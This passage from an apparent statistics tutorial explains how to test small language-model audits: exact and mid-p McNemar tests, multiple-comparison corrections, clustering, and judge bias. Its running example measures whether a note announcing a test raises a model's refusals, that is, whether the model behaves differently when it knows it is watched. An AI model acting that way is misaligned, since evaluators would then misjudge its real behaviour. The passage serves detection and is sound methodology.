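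Auditors choose the number of prompt pairs, though, and the model's behaviour determines how many of them are discordant. In the invented audit, 49 of the 96 pairs are discordant, about half. Suppose that every pair has a one-in-two chance of being discordant and that the true direction share is 0.9. This is a very large effect, since it means that the note raises the refusal rate by 40 percentage points. A single branch then passes Bonferroni with the following probabilities:

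- 3% with 12 prompt pairs
- 29% with 20 prompt pairs
- 62% with 30 prompt pairs

Without any correction, the power with 12 prompt pairs would be 32%. Correcting for eight branches removes about nine tenths of that already low power. With five pairs, the power is zero even without a correction. An effect is harder to detect in models that change their answers less often. If only one pair in four is discordant and the direction share remains 0.9, the note raises refusals by 20 percentage points, and 30 pairs give a power of 12%.

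### What simulations of small evaluations found

These calculations hold the direction share and the rate of discordant pairs fixed. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) uses simulation to cover a much wider range of conditions. Its aim was to choose default methods for evalstats, a software library for analysing AI evaluations that have fewer than 100 items.

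For yes/no scores, the simulations compared two systems that answer the same items. Arawjo varied the pass rate from 2% to 98%, how closely the two systems' successes and failures matched across items, and the true difference between the systems, which was zero, small or moderate. In further scenarios, nearly all disagreements favored the same system. Arawjo simulated 300 evaluations for each combination of settings and sample size. Arawjo also drew small samples from real benchmark results and created cases without a true difference by randomly swapping the two systems' scores on each item.

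The simulations included both the exact McNemar test and its *mid-p* version, which counts half the probability of splits as uneven as the observed one and the full probability of more uneven splits. In Branch B, the exact p-value of 18/256, or 0.070, counts 16 sequences that are as uneven as the observed 7–1 split and two that are more uneven. The mid-p version counts only half of the 16, which gives 10/256, or 0.039.

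| Simulated yes/no scores, nominal level 0.05 | Exact McNemar | Mid-p McNemar |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, 20 items | 0.003 | 0.009 |
| False positive rate, 50 items | 0.011 | 0.023 |
| False positive rate, 100 items | 0.018 | 0.032 |
| Highest false positive rate in any setting | 0.053 | 0.077 |
| Average power | 0.284 | 0.332 |

With 20 items, the exact test gave a false positive in 0.3% of cases, although the auditor would have accepted 5%. Each item corresponds to a prompt pair, whether or not the pair is discordant. Two similar systems disagree on few of 20 items, and with fewer than six disagreements the test can't reject the null hypothesis. On the real benchmark data, the false positive rates at 20 items were also below 5%, at 0.8% for the exact test and 2.1% for mid-p.

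Arawjo recommends mid-p for yes/no scores. It has somewhat more power than the exact test, but it doesn't guarantee the stated error rate. With five discordant pairs, a 5–0 split has a mid-p value of 1/32, or 0.031, which is significant at the 0.05 level, even though chance produces a completely one-sided split with probability 0.0625. The exact test's true false positive rate can't exceed 5%, but noise puts its highest rate in the table at 5.3%, so the 7.7% for mid-p is probably also somewhat too high.

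The proofs behind Bonferroni and Holm require each p-value to be valid by itself, so they don't cover mid-p values. In the simulations, Holm with mid-p values still worked well on average, with a family-wise error rate of 0.2% for 15 items and 3.8% for 1,000. That average offers little reassurance to an auditor defending a claim about one branch with five discordant pairs, because that branch, tested alone, still has a 6.25% risk of a false positive. In the invented audit, the choice of p-value makes no difference after correction. Branch B's mid-p value of 0.039 becomes 0.31 under Bonferroni.

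Arawjo also compared corrections for evaluations in which every system is tested against every other. The next table shows the results for yes/no scores, averaged over all sample sizes. Power here is the share of evaluations in which the best system differs significantly from each of the others.

| Correction | False alarm in family, simulated data | Power, simulated data | False alarm in family, real data | Power, real data |
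|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.023 | 0.210 | 0.020 | 0.120 |
| Holm | 0.023 | 0.219 | 0.020 | 0.134 |
| Shaffer | 0.023 | 0.228 | 0.020 | 0.151 |
| Romano-Wolf | 0.035 | 0.228 | 0.042 | 0.143 |
| BH | 0.025 | 0.260 | 0.021 | 0.153 |

*Romano-Wolf* is a stepwise procedure like Holm, but it finds its thresholds by resampling the items. Resampling preserves the tendency of comparisons that share items to come out alike, so the procedure corrects less than it would for unrelated tests. Arawjo recommends Romano-Wolf for 30 or more items, and *Shaffer's procedure* for fewer items or whenever one of the systems has fewer than five cases of its rarer outcome. On the real data, Romano-Wolf had a family-wise error rate of 7.8% with ten items and 2.5% with 30.

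The table supports Romano-Wolf less strongly than this advice suggests. Its error rate is closer to the permitted 5%, but it has the same power as Shaffer's procedure on the simulated data and slightly less on the real data. The simulations show no clear reason to choose it for small audits with yes/no labels.

Shaffer's procedure has no advantage over Holm for branches either, because its advantage depends on logical links between the comparisons. If two systems X and Y really differ, a third system Z can't be equal to both, so at most one of the two remaining null hypotheses is true. After rejecting the first hypothesis, Shaffer's procedure can therefore test the next at 0.05, while Holm tests it at 0.025. But an effect on topic A is compatible with any combination of effects and non-effects on topics B to H, so Shaffer's procedure becomes identical to Holm. Romano-Wolf also loses its main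 advantage if every branch has its own requests, since the results are then independent. It could still be useful in an audit that translates the same requests into several languages.

The evalstats library reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Arawjo describes this cutoff as loosely informed by the simulations, in which false positives were hardest to control at that size without losing power. Each branch of the invented audit has 12 pairs, which is below the cutoff. The exact McNemar test controls the false positive rate with any number of pairs, but with fewer than 15, there are usually too few discordant pairs for a result to remain significant after correction.

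### Corrections that take the small counts into account

Bonferroni divides the significance level by eight because eight tests could each raise a false alarm. But branches E to H can't produce a p-value of 0.05 or less, so they can't raise a false alarm. Ristl, Xi and colleagues (2016) note in *Optimal exact tests for multiple binary endpoints* that an auditor can leave out every test whose lowest possible p-value exceeds the significance level for the whole family. Leaving out E to H reduces the count to four branches and raises the Bonferroni threshold from 0.00625 to 0.05/4 = 0.0125.

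*Tarone's procedure*, from 1990, goes further. Branch D can reach 0.05 but not 0.0125, so it can't raise a false alarm at the new threshold either. The procedure looks for the smallest divisor that is large enough for the branches that can still pass:

1. For $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, count the branches whose minimum attainable p-value is at or below $\alpha/k$.
2. Stop at the first $k$ for which the count is no larger than $k$.
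3. Reject the null hypothesis in every branch whose p-value is at or below $\alpha/k$.

In the invented audit, the minimum attainable p-values of branches A, B, C and D are 0.0039, 0.0078, 0.0020 and 0.031. The search stops at the first $k$ for which no more than $k$ branches can reach the threshold. At $k = 1$, the threshold is 0.05, and all four branches can reach it. At $k = 2$, it is 0.025, and A, B and C can reach it. At $k = 3$, it is 0.0167, and the same three can reach it, so the search stops. Branch A passes with a p-value of 0.0039, and B and C fail with 0.070 and 0.344.

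The family-wise error rate is at most 5% because only branches A, B and C can have p-values below 0.0167. If a branch has no effect, the probability of this is at most 0.0167, and the probabilities for the three branches add up to at most 0.05. Like Bonferroni, the procedure needs no assumption about how the branches depend on one another.

Oddly, raising the significance level in Tarone's procedure can make a finding lose significance. At a level of 9%, the procedure would use $k = 3$ and a threshold of 0.030. At 10%, the threshold for $k = 3$ would be high enough for branch D to reach, so $k$ rises to four and the threshold drops to 0.025. A branch with a p-value of 0.028 would then be significant at 9% but not at 10%. Hommel and Krummenauer fixed this flaw by rejecting a hypothesis if Tarone's procedure rejects it at any level up to the chosen one. They also built a stepwise version, which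 removes the rejected branches and repeats the calculation with the rest. In the example, removing A raises the threshold to 0.025, but no other branch becomes significant.

Zhu and Guo (2019), in *Familywise Error Rate Controlling Procedures for Discrete Data*, use all the p-values that each test can produce, not just the smallest. Let $F_j(p)$ be the probability that branch $j$, if it has no effect, gives a p-value of $p$ or less. For an exact test this is the largest attainable p-value that doesn't exceed $p$, or zero if there is none. Their modified Bonferroni procedure adds these probabilities over all branches to get the adjusted p-value of branch $i$:

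$$\tilde{p}_i = \min\left(1,\; \sum_{j=1}^{m} F_j(p_i)\right)$$

For branch A, with a p-value of 0.0039, only two terms in the sum are above zero. Branch A contributes 0.0039. Branch C contributes 0.0020, the p-value of a 10–0 split, because its next attainable p-value, 0.021, exceeds 0.0039. The other branches add zero because they can't produce a p-value as low as 0.0039. The adjusted p-value for branch A is 0.0059, compared with 0.031 under ordinary Bonferroni. For branch B, the adjusted p-value is 0.22, compared with 0.56 under Bonferroni.

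Zhu and Guo prove that their procedure controls the family-wise error rate under any dependence between the tests and rejects every hypothesis that Tarone's procedure rejects. They also give a Holm-type version with the same guarantee. The table compares the thresholds in the invented audit and lists the splits that would pass.

| Procedure | Threshold | Splits that would pass |
|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | 0.00625 | 9–0 in A, 10–0 in C |
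| Bonferroni without E to H | 0.0125 | 9–0 in A, 10–0 in C, 8–0 in B |
| Tarone | 0.0167 | 9–0 in A, 10–0 in C, 8–0 in B |
| Zhu and Guo, modified Bonferroni | 0.0215 | 9–0 in A, 10–0 or 9–1 in C, 8–0 in B |

The threshold more than triples, but only two more splits pass. Tarone's higher threshold has no advantage in this audit over leaving out E to H, because no branch has an attainable p-value between 0.0125 and 0.0167. Branch B's actual 7–1 split fails under all four procedures.

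All these gains require the branches to have different numbers of discordant pairs. If every branch has the same number, every $F_j$ is the same, the sum equals $m$ times the p-value, and the modified Bonferroni procedure rejects the same branches as the ordinary one.

### Discrete versions of BH

Heyse applied the same idea to the false discovery rate in 2011. His procedure replaces each p-value with the average of the probabilities $F_j$ over all branches,

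$$\bar{F}(p) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} F_j(p)$$

and then runs BH on the results. For branch B, the average is 0.225/8 = 0.028. At rank 2 of 8, this gives an adjusted p-value of 0.11, compared with 0.28 under BH. Döhler, Durand and Roquain (2017), in *Improving the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure for Discrete Tests*, show that Heyse's procedure rejects every hypothesis that BH rejects, and exactly the same ones if all tests have the same attainable p-values. An audit with six discordant pairs in each of eight branches would therefore still need five completely one-sided branches.

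Heyse's procedure has a more serious problem, which is that it doesn't always keep the false discovery rate below the chosen level. A bound that Döhler and colleagues prove for independent tests helps to explain why. Let $\tau_k$ be the threshold that applies when the procedure rejects $k$ hypotheses. Then

$$\text{FDR} \le \sum_{i=1}^{m} \max_{k} \frac{F_i(\tau_k)}{k}$$

Under BH, $\tau_k$ equals $k\alpha/m$, so each branch contributes at most $\alpha/m$, however many hypotheses BH rejects, and the sum is at most $\alpha$. Heyse's thresholds limit only the total over all branches, separately for each $k$. One branch may make its largest contribution when the procedure rejects one hypothesis, and another when it rejects five, so the sum of these maxima can exceed $\alpha$. The usual proof therefore fails, and Heller and Gur, and Döhler in earlier work, constructed cases in which the false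 discovery rate exceeds its limit.

Döhler and colleagues repair the procedure by making each probability slightly larger. In one version they replace $F_i(p)$ with

$$\frac{F_i(p)}{1-F_i(p)}$$

and work upwards from the smallest p-value, stopping at the first failure, as Holm does. They prove that this controls the false discovery rate for independent tests. The adjustment costs little when p-values are small. Branch A keeps an adjusted p-value of 0.0059, and branch B's rises from 0.11 to 0.12. A second version starts from the largest p-value, like BH, and makes a somewhat larger adjustment. It can occasionally reject less than BH, but it always rejects at least what BH would reject at a level of 0.048 instead of 0.05. The proofs suit an audit with separate requests for each topic, but they don't cover branches that share templates.

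The gain can determine whether an analysis finds anything. *DiscreteFDR* (Durand, Junge and colleagues, 2019), which presents software for these procedures, gives an artificial example that compares two medical treatments in each of nine populations. Few patients responded to either treatment, so each test has only a few possible p-values. BH finds no significant differences, with a smallest adjusted p-value of 0.096, while the discrete procedure finds two.

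Real and simulated data suggest expecting less from the discrete procedures. Döhler and colleagues analysed reports of amnesia as a side effect of 2,446 drugs. BH flagged 24 drugs, and the discrete procedures flagged 27. In their simulations, two groups of 25 people differed on some of 800 or 2,000 yes/no outcomes. When the true rates were 10% and 15%, or 10% and 25%, neither BH nor any discrete procedure had useful power. The discrete procedures did clearly better than BH only when the rates were 10% and 40%. BH is stricter than necessary with small counts, and the discrete procedures correct for this, so they help with strong effects that BH narrowly misses. They help little when the p-values aren't small to begin with, as in branches B to H.

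### Which branches an auditor may drop

Tarone's procedure lets an auditor count the discordant pairs in every branch, drop the branches with too few, and correct only for the rest. This is valid even though the auditor has already seen part of the data, because if the feature has no effect, the number of discordant pairs carries no information about the direction of the changes.

Dropping branches by direction destroys the guarantee. Suppose that all eight branches have nine discordant pairs and that the note has no effect anywhere. The auditor looks at the splits, keeps the most uneven branch and tests it alone at the 0.05 level. A branch passes with a 9–0 or 8–1 split in either direction, which has a probability of 0.039. The risk that at least one of the eight does so is

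$$1 - (1 - 0.039)^8 \approx 0.27$$

The auditor would report a false alarm in about one audit in four. Less blatant choices, such as leaving out branches because they split evenly or lean against the suspected direction, also raise the false alarm rate, but by less.

The minimum number of discordant pairs must also come from a rule that doesn't depend on the directions. In the invented audit, a minimum of nine keeps branches A and C, while a minimum of ten keeps only C. An auditor who already knows that branch A is completely one-sided has a reason to prefer nine. The auditor can avoid this bias by fixing the rule in advance, or by having someone count the discordant pairs without revealing which prompt in each pair the model refused.

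Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) apply a rule of this kind in *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior*. They study whether language models soften their claims more or less depending on which model they reply to. They use the same 10,000 opening posts for each pairing of models, mark each reply as hedged or not, and compare pairings with exact two-sided McNemar tests and a Holm correction. They exclude comparisons with fewer than 20 discordant pairs as underpowered. This rule uses only the total number of discordant pairs, so it doesn't favour either direction.

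A minimum of 20 discordant pairs is far more than a completely one-sided branch needs to reach significance, but it is a reasonable standard for power. With eight tests under Bonferroni, 20 discordant pairs give 87% power if the true direction share is 0.9, and 41% if it is 0.8. No branch of the invented audit could meet this minimum, since each has only 12 prompt pairs. If about half of all pairs are discordant, the auditor would need about 40 prompt pairs per branch, or 320 instead of 96 for the whole audit.

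## What counts as one observation

The proofs of the corrections described so far assume that, in a branch without an effect, the probability of a p-value at or below any level $x$ is at most $x$. If the auditor's test doesn't meet this condition, multiplying its p-value by eight won't fix that. In language model audits, this usually happens because the auditor counts repeated answers as separate observations, uses approximations that need more data than the audit has, or relies on a judge model whose errors are mostly in one direction.

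### Repeated answers to the same prompts

Sampling another answer takes much less work than writing another prompt pair, so an auditor with only six pairs might run each pair 20 times and test 120 results. Suppose the model refuses only with the note in all 20 runs of four pairs, and only without the note in all 20 runs of the other two. The six discordant pairs split 4–2, which gives a p-value of 0.69, but counting all 120 results separately gives an 80–40 split and a p-value of 0.0003. A Bonferroni correction for eight branches raises the smaller p-value to 0.003, so the branch still looks like a strong finding.

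If the note has no general effect and the wording of each pair shifts the result in a random direction, the branch avoids a false alarm only when the six pairs split 3–3. The probability of that split is 20/64, so the branch gives a false alarm 69% of the time, even at the Bonferroni level of 0.00625.

Most models are less consistent than this. The *intraclass correlation* $\rho$ measures how similar repeated results from the same pair are. It is 1 if they are always identical, and 0 if they are no more alike than results from different pairs. With $k$ results per pair, the variance of the overall average is larger than it would be for independent results by a factor called the *design effect*:

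$$1 + (k-1)\rho$$

The formula comes from survey sampling, and *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) credits it to Kish (1965). With $\rho = 0.5$ and 20 results per pair, the design effect is 10.5, so the 120 results are worth about 120/10.5, or 11, independent ones. Sampling more results from the same pairs adds almost nothing, because $n$ pairs can never be worth more than $n/\rho$ independent results, which is 12 here.

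The value of $\rho$ depends on the model and the material. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example in which a model's success rate varies evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. The variance between questions is 1/12 and the average variance between answers to the same question is 1/6, so $\rho$ is 1/3. Qiu measured the correlation for related problems in two real benchmarks. GSM-Symbolic generates many variants of a school maths problem from one template, and templates accounted for about three quarters of the variance in a small maths model's success rates. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the repository accounted for about 3% of the variance in a typical system's results.

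The table applies these values to six groups of 20 results.

| Intraclass correlation | Worth of 120 results | Limit with unlimited repetition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.034 (tasks from one repository) | 73 | 176 |
| 0.33 (Miller's example) | 16 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 12 |
| 0.74 (variants of one template) | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6 | 6 |

Repeated answers are still useful if the auditor reduces them to one number per pair, such as the refusal rate with the note minus the rate without it, and tests the six numbers. Miller recommends averaging this way and warns against computing a standard error from all the answers pooled together. In his example, a second answer to each question reduces the variance of the average score by a third, and four answers reduce it by half. Repetition can't reduce it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of questions. With six pairs, the two-sided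 exact p-value also can't fall below 0.031, however many answers are collected for each pair.

An auditor might instead lower the sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, to zero. The model then gives nearly the same answer every time, so repeating a question is pointless, but the result isn't more precise. In another of Miller's examples, moving from temperature one to zero triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4, which equals the total variance of a single answer sampled at temperature one. The variance now comes from the choice of questions, so averaging over repeated answers can't reduce it.

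### These prompts, or prompts of this kind

The 80–40 split does provide good evidence (p = 0.0003) that the note changes the model's behaviour on at least one of these six pairs. If the note changed nothing on any of them, each of the 120 discordant results would be a fair coin toss and would count as one observation. This may be all an auditor needs if the audit is only about these exact prompts, for instance because a company uses them in its product.

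Audit reports usually make a broader claim, such as "the model refuses more medical questions when a note announces a test". This claim is about medical questions in general, but the auditor has observed only six pairs. Miller treats the questions in an evaluation as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population. Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), a summary of his paper, describes the quantity of interest as the average over all possible questions rather than over those in the test. An auditor who writes the six pairs hasn't drawn them at random, so even a correct p-value supports the broader claim only if they are reasonably typical of medical questions.

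Singh, Le and colleagues (2026) state this limit when they discuss corrections in *Detecting Hidden Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models*. They built a score for whether a model behaves as if it had been told to reason step by step when it hasn't been. They tested two versions of a small model on four sets of 50 questions, using two software set-ups, and corrected the 16 resulting tests together. Seven tests were significant without correction and six after Holm correction. The test that lost significance was a control task on simple arithmetic, where they expected no effect.

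The corrections worked as intended, but the model gave a single, deterministic answer to each question under each instruction. The p-values therefore reflect variation between questions, not how much the model's answers would vary under random sampling. Singh and colleagues write that "no p-value adjustment changes what the test is a test of". The agreement between the two software set-ups shows that the result doesn't depend on the software, but it doesn't extend the claim to new questions.

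If an audit reuses requests in translation or fills templates with different names, the independent unit is the original request or the template. Statisticians call the prompts derived from it a *cluster*. Miller introduced *clustered standard errors*, a tool from the social sciences, to language model evaluation. Let $n$ be the number of questions and $e_{ci}$ the score on question $i$ of cluster $c$ minus the average score. The formula adds a term to the square of the ordinary standard error:

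$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{c}\,\sum_{i<j} e_{ci}\,e_{cj}$$

Each product multiplies the deviations of two scores in the same cluster from the average. It is positive if both scores lie on the same side of the average, so similar scores within clusters increase the standard error. If the scores within a cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out, leaving the ordinary standard error. For a paired audit, the auditor replaces the scores with the differences in score between the two prompts.

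With Anthropic's models, the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H and 3.05 times on DROP, both of which ask several questions about each text. On MGSM, which has 250 maths problems, each in ten languages, the ratio was 1.88, so its 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

Clustered standard errors need many clusters, and a small audit doesn't have them. Qiu tested a related method that estimates uncertainty by resampling whole clusters. On GSM-Symbolic, intervals that should have contained the true score 95% of the time did so 97% of the time with 50 templates, but only 85% with ten. On SWE-bench, the figure was 53% with two repositories. With one repository it was zero, because a single cluster contains no information about how clusters differ.

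Qiu estimates $\rho$ from earlier results and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. This brought coverage back to between 93% and 98% for the average score. An auditor who has run a similar audit before could do the same, but a $\rho$ estimated from different material may be far off, as the gap between 0.74 and 0.034 shows. With no earlier data, it is safer to compute one difference per cluster and run an exact test on those differences.

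### When many tests share the same wordings

An audit of user groups might describe 50 different users to a model and pair each description with the same few requests. In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) measured how often counting each user as an observation leads to false alarms. They had ten models play shoppers of different ages, incomes and occupations, and asked whether the shopper would be interested in a product that a customer had described. They then split 50 paraphrases of a sentence about buying sneakers into two halves and compared the halves. Both halves describe the same product, so any significant difference between them is a false alarm.

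With 50 shoppers, ten paraphrases and five repetitions, a sign test that counted each shopper as an observation gave a false alarm in 31% to 71% of cases for nine of the ten models. The tenth always answered yes. The test fails because all the shoppers see the same sentences. If one half of the paraphrases happens to contain wordings that make the model more likely to say yes, many shoppers' answers shift together, and the test treats this one chance difference as dozens of independent observations.

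Helm and Priebe propose a test that counts paraphrases instead:

1. For each paraphrase, average the difference between the two messages over all shoppers and repetitions.
2. Average these differences over the paraphrases.
3. Flip the sign of each paraphrase's difference at random, many times, and recompute the overall average each time.
4. Take as the p-value the share of recomputed averages that are at least as far from zero as the real one.

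In the same setting, this test gave false alarms in 2% to 8% of cases, close to the intended 5%. The results for five paraphrases are harder to interpret. Five signs have only 32 combinations, so the exact p-value can't be below 2/32, or 0.0625. Yet the paper reports that the test detected a preference between sneakers and boots at the 0.05 level up to 67% of the time. The procedure as printed can't produce that rate. It can only occasionally give a p-value below 0.05, when the random sign flips cover the combinations unevenly.

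The practical advice doesn't depend on those figures. With 50 shoppers and 100 answers per shopper for each message, using 20 paraphrases with five repetitions each detected the preference in 90% to 100% of cases for three of the models. Five paraphrases with 20 repetitions each require the same number of answers, but an exact test on five paraphrases has no power at the 0.05 level.

Shared wording affects prompt pairs less than it affected the sneaker comparison, because both prompts in a pair contain the same request. If a wording makes refusal more likely both with and without the note, much of its effect cancels out. But if the note's effect varies with the wording, that variation doesn't cancel. An audit that reuses the same 12 requests for every user group therefore still has 12 independent units, however many groups it adds.

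### Approximate tests on a few differences

Suppose an auditor scores answers from 0 to 1 and finds differences of 0.20, 0.21, 0.19, 0.20 and 0.22 between the two prompts in five pairs. The average is 0.204 and its standard error is 0.0051. The *t-test* divides the average by the standard error, which gives a $t$ of 40 and a p-value of about 0.000002. An exact test on the same data flips the signs of the differences in all 32 possible ways. Only the observed pattern and its mirror image give an average this far from zero, so the p-value is 2/32, or 0.0625.

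The gap between these results comes from the t-test's assumption that the differences are independent draws from a normal distribution. Under this assumption, five values close to 0.20 imply a narrow distribution in which differences of zero or less almost never occur. But five pairs provide little evidence about rare cases. Suppose the difference is about 0.2 in four fifths of all possible pairs and −0.8 in the rest. The true average is then zero, but in $0.8^5$, or 33%, of such audits, all five sampled pairs would come from the larger group and give a value of $t$ like the one above.

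The exact test also makes assumptions. Its null hypothesis is that a difference of any given size is as likely to be negative as positive, which holds if the note does nothing but can fail even when the average difference is zero. In the lopsided example, six pairs would all come from the larger group 26% of the time, and the exact test would then reject with a p-value of 0.031. This risk falls towards 5% as the number of pairs grows. Even with few pairs, the exact test never gives a p-value like 0.000002, because it doesn't involve inferring the shape of the whole distribution from a handful of values.

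Yes/no labels have the same problem. Miller's formula for paired comparisons divides the average difference by its standard error and treats the result as normally distributed. In branch A of the invented audit, nine pairs have a difference of 1 and three have a difference of 0. The average is 0.75, the standard error is 0.13, and the p-value is about 0.00000001, while the exact test gives 0.0039. For branch B, the formula gives 0.010 instead of 0.070. That is below the BH threshold of 0.0125 for the second rank, so branch B would also count as a finding under BH.

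Miller bases his formulas on the *central limit theorem*, which says that the average of many independent observations is approximately normal, and he presents them for evaluations with many questions. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) examined how badly these formulas perform with fewer questions. In each experiment, they drew 100 true success rates and simulated 200 datasets for each rate at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), or 80,000 datasets in all. They then counted how often each kind of interval contained the true value.

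Even with 100 independent questions, the usual 95% normal interval contained the true success rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. It also fails when all the results are the same, because the estimated standard error is then zero. Branch A's nine discordant pairs are all in the same direction, so the normal interval for its direction share runs from 1 to 1. The *Wilson interval*, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single proportion, runs from 0.70 to 1.

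Intervals for paired comparisons and those based on clustered standard errors also had poor coverage in small samples. Only Bayesian intervals, which combine the data with an assumed starting distribution for the true rates, came close to 95% coverage in these settings. The comparison favours them somewhat, because the main simulations drew the true rates from that same distribution. When Bowyer and colleagues used other distributions, the Bayesian intervals generally still did no worse than the normal-approximation intervals. Arawjo later found that a simpler interval for paired yes/no data, by Bonett and Price, has better worst-case coverage than Bowyer and colleagues' Bayesian interval. In a branch with a dozen pairs, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value without any of these approximations.

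### Labels from a judge model

Many audits use a second language model as a judge to decide whether an answer is a refusal or how good it is. Researchers usually check the judge against human labels on a small sample, report high agreement and run their tests on the judge's labels. But high agreement doesn't rule out errors that favour one side of the comparison.

Suppose the model under audit never refuses, but the judge mistakes some careful answers for refusals. The model writes more cautiously with the note, so the judge mislabels 15% of its answers, compared with 5% without the note. The judge is right about 90% of all answers, yet in 77% of the discordant pairs it will label only the answer with the note a refusal. Collecting more data makes a false alarm more likely. A branch of 12 pairs would rarely cause one, since only about two pairs would be discordant. In an audit with 200 pairs,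 about 37 would be discordant, and a typical split of 28–9 has a p-value of 0.003.

Arawjo simulated judges with many combinations of bias and random error. For ratings on a five-point scale, false positives were most frequent when agreement with humans was 0.80 to 0.90 on several common measures, a range researchers often call "almost perfect". The rate returned to 5% only above 0.99. A likely reason is that a judge with little random error agrees well with humans but also repeats its bias consistently, which makes the bias easy for a test to detect. For yes/no labels, higher agreement reduced the risk but didn't remove it. At a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect), false positives still occurred in about 37% of tests.

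Judge bias can also hide a real effect. Arawjo gives an example using synthetic data on 60 practice job interviews, where new writing rules improve a model's feedback by 1.5 points out of 25 but also make it shorter. The simulated judge prefers long answers, so its scores show a difference of −0.08 points (95% interval −1.15 to 0.98). After a correction based on 15 human-labelled interviews, the estimate is 1.43 points (interval 0.53 to 2.32). The judge's agreement with the human labels was 0.83, so it would have passed the agreement check despite this bias.

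The correction is called *prediction-powered inference*. In its basic form, it takes the judge's average over all items and adds the average gap between human and judge on a random subset that humans have labelled:

$$\text{corrected estimate} = \bar{J}_{\text{all}} + \left(\bar{H}_{\text{subset}} - \bar{J}_{\text{subset}}\right)$$

Suppose a judge finds that a note raises refusals by 10 percentage points across 1,000 pairs. On 100 randomly chosen pairs, the judge finds a rise of 9 points and humans find 2. The judge overstates the rise by 7 points, so the corrected estimate is 3 points. The test must also account for the uncertainty in that 7-point gap, which was estimated from only 100 pairs. Arawjo's version gives the judge less weight when its labels predict the human ones poorly. Its false positive rate stayed near 5% in the simulations, as long as humans labelled a random selection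 of items. Those items must also not be used to tune the judge, or the correction would underestimate the judge's errors.

The benefit depends on the squared correlation $r^2$ between judge and human labels. If humans label $N_{\text{lab}}$ of $N$ items, the corrected result is about as precise as one from

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1 - r^2\left(1 - N_{\text{lab}}/N\right)}$$

human labels. With 30 labelled items out of 1,000 and an $r^2$ of 0.4, which Arawjo gives as the minimum worth aiming for, the 30 labels are worth about 49. If the auditor has only the 96 pairs of the invented audit and labels 30 of them, they are worth about 41, which is fewer than half the labels that a person could provide by reading everything.

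A single branch of 12 pairs is too small for the correction. Arawjo's software requires at least 50 items and 15 human labels, and he recommends 30 labels per condition. He advises using a judge only when there is too much material to label by hand. The invented audit has 192 answers, which one person can label in a day or so. The labeler shouldn't see which prompt produced each answer, because knowing about the note could bias a human's labels too.

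## Which tests to correct together, and whether to correct

Every correction depends on the number of tests in the family. The auditor has to choose that number, and the choice can decide whether a branch counts as a finding. Suppose the auditor runs the invented audit on two more models, using the same eight topics. Branch A still has nine changed answers and a p-value of 0.0039, but the audit now contains 24 tests. The Bonferroni threshold falls from 0.00625 to 0.0021, A's adjusted p-value rises from 0.031 to 0.094, and A is no longer significant. One extra model, for a total of 16 tests, would have been enough, because a 9–0 branch stays significant under Bonferroni only in a family of 12 tests or fewer.

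### The claim determines the family

A family should contain every test that could have led the auditor to make the same kind of claim. If the auditor would have reported any topic that stood out, the tests for all eight topics belong in the family, even if the report discusses only topic A.

| Claim about branch A | Tests in the family | Bonferroni-adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| The note raises refusals on topic A, the one topic the auditor set out to test | 1 | 0.0039 |
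| Of eight topics, the note clearly raises refusals on topic A | 8 | 0.031 |
| Of three models and eight topics, the clearest effect is in the first model on topic A | 24 | 0.094 |

An auditor can claim that the note raises refusals on every topic without correcting for multiple comparisons, as long as every branch is significant at 0.05. The claim is false if even one branch has no effect, but the auditor would then make it only if that branch gave a false alarm, which has at most a 5% chance. The invented audit can't support this claim, because four of its branches have too few discordant pairs to reach 0.05.

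An auditor who reports on each of the three models separately can correct for eight tests in each report, because each report makes claims about only one model. The chance of at least one false alarm across the three reports is then up to 14%. A regulator who reads all three and quotes the worst branch is choosing from the results of 24 tests, so each report should mention the other two audits.

Branch A is not significant after a Bonferroni correction for 24 tests, partly because the correction counts branches that can't produce a false positive. If the other two models had the same numbers of discordant pairs as the first, Tarone's procedure would divide 0.05 by seven instead of 24. Branch A's p-value would be below the resulting threshold of 0.0071.

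In *Beyond Third-Person Audits*, Abeliuk, Alarcón and colleagues (2026) correct for fewer tests than their claim covers. They asked three models for advice in nine domains, such as employment, and gave the user a Chilean name associated with high or low social status. Differences averaged over all domains were small and mostly not significant, so they concentrate on employment, where the effects were largest. They control the false discovery rate within each comparison of word use, but not across domains, models and measures.

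Abeliuk and colleagues score each answer on about ten numerical measures, including sentiment, length and sentence structure. Ten measures, nine domains and three models make 270 tests for social status alone. If names had no effect, 13 or 14 of these would be significant at 0.05 on average, and a p-value just below 0.001 wouldn't survive Bonferroni. They acknowledge this and ask readers to treat the pattern in employment as descriptive, but they conclude less cautiously that social status "systematically" shifts the answers, most consistently in employment. Yet GPT-4o mini wrote more positively to high-status users and Qwen-2.5 to low-status ones, while Qwen-3.6 showed no significant difference in tone. Employment was consistent only in that most of the models treated the two groups differently there in some way.

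### Choices that leave no trace in the list of tests

A report may list eight tests when the auditor could have run many more. The auditor could measure refusals, hedging or answer length, and could choose whether to count a partial answer as a refusal. With eight branches, three measures and two labelling rules, there are 48 possible tests. Bonferroni would then require a p-value of 0.0010, or 11 discordant pairs that all change in the same direction. Because the measures overlap, correcting for 48 tests would be too strict, but correcting for eight would be too lenient. If the auditor chose the measure after seeing the answers, nobody can work out how many tests to correct for.

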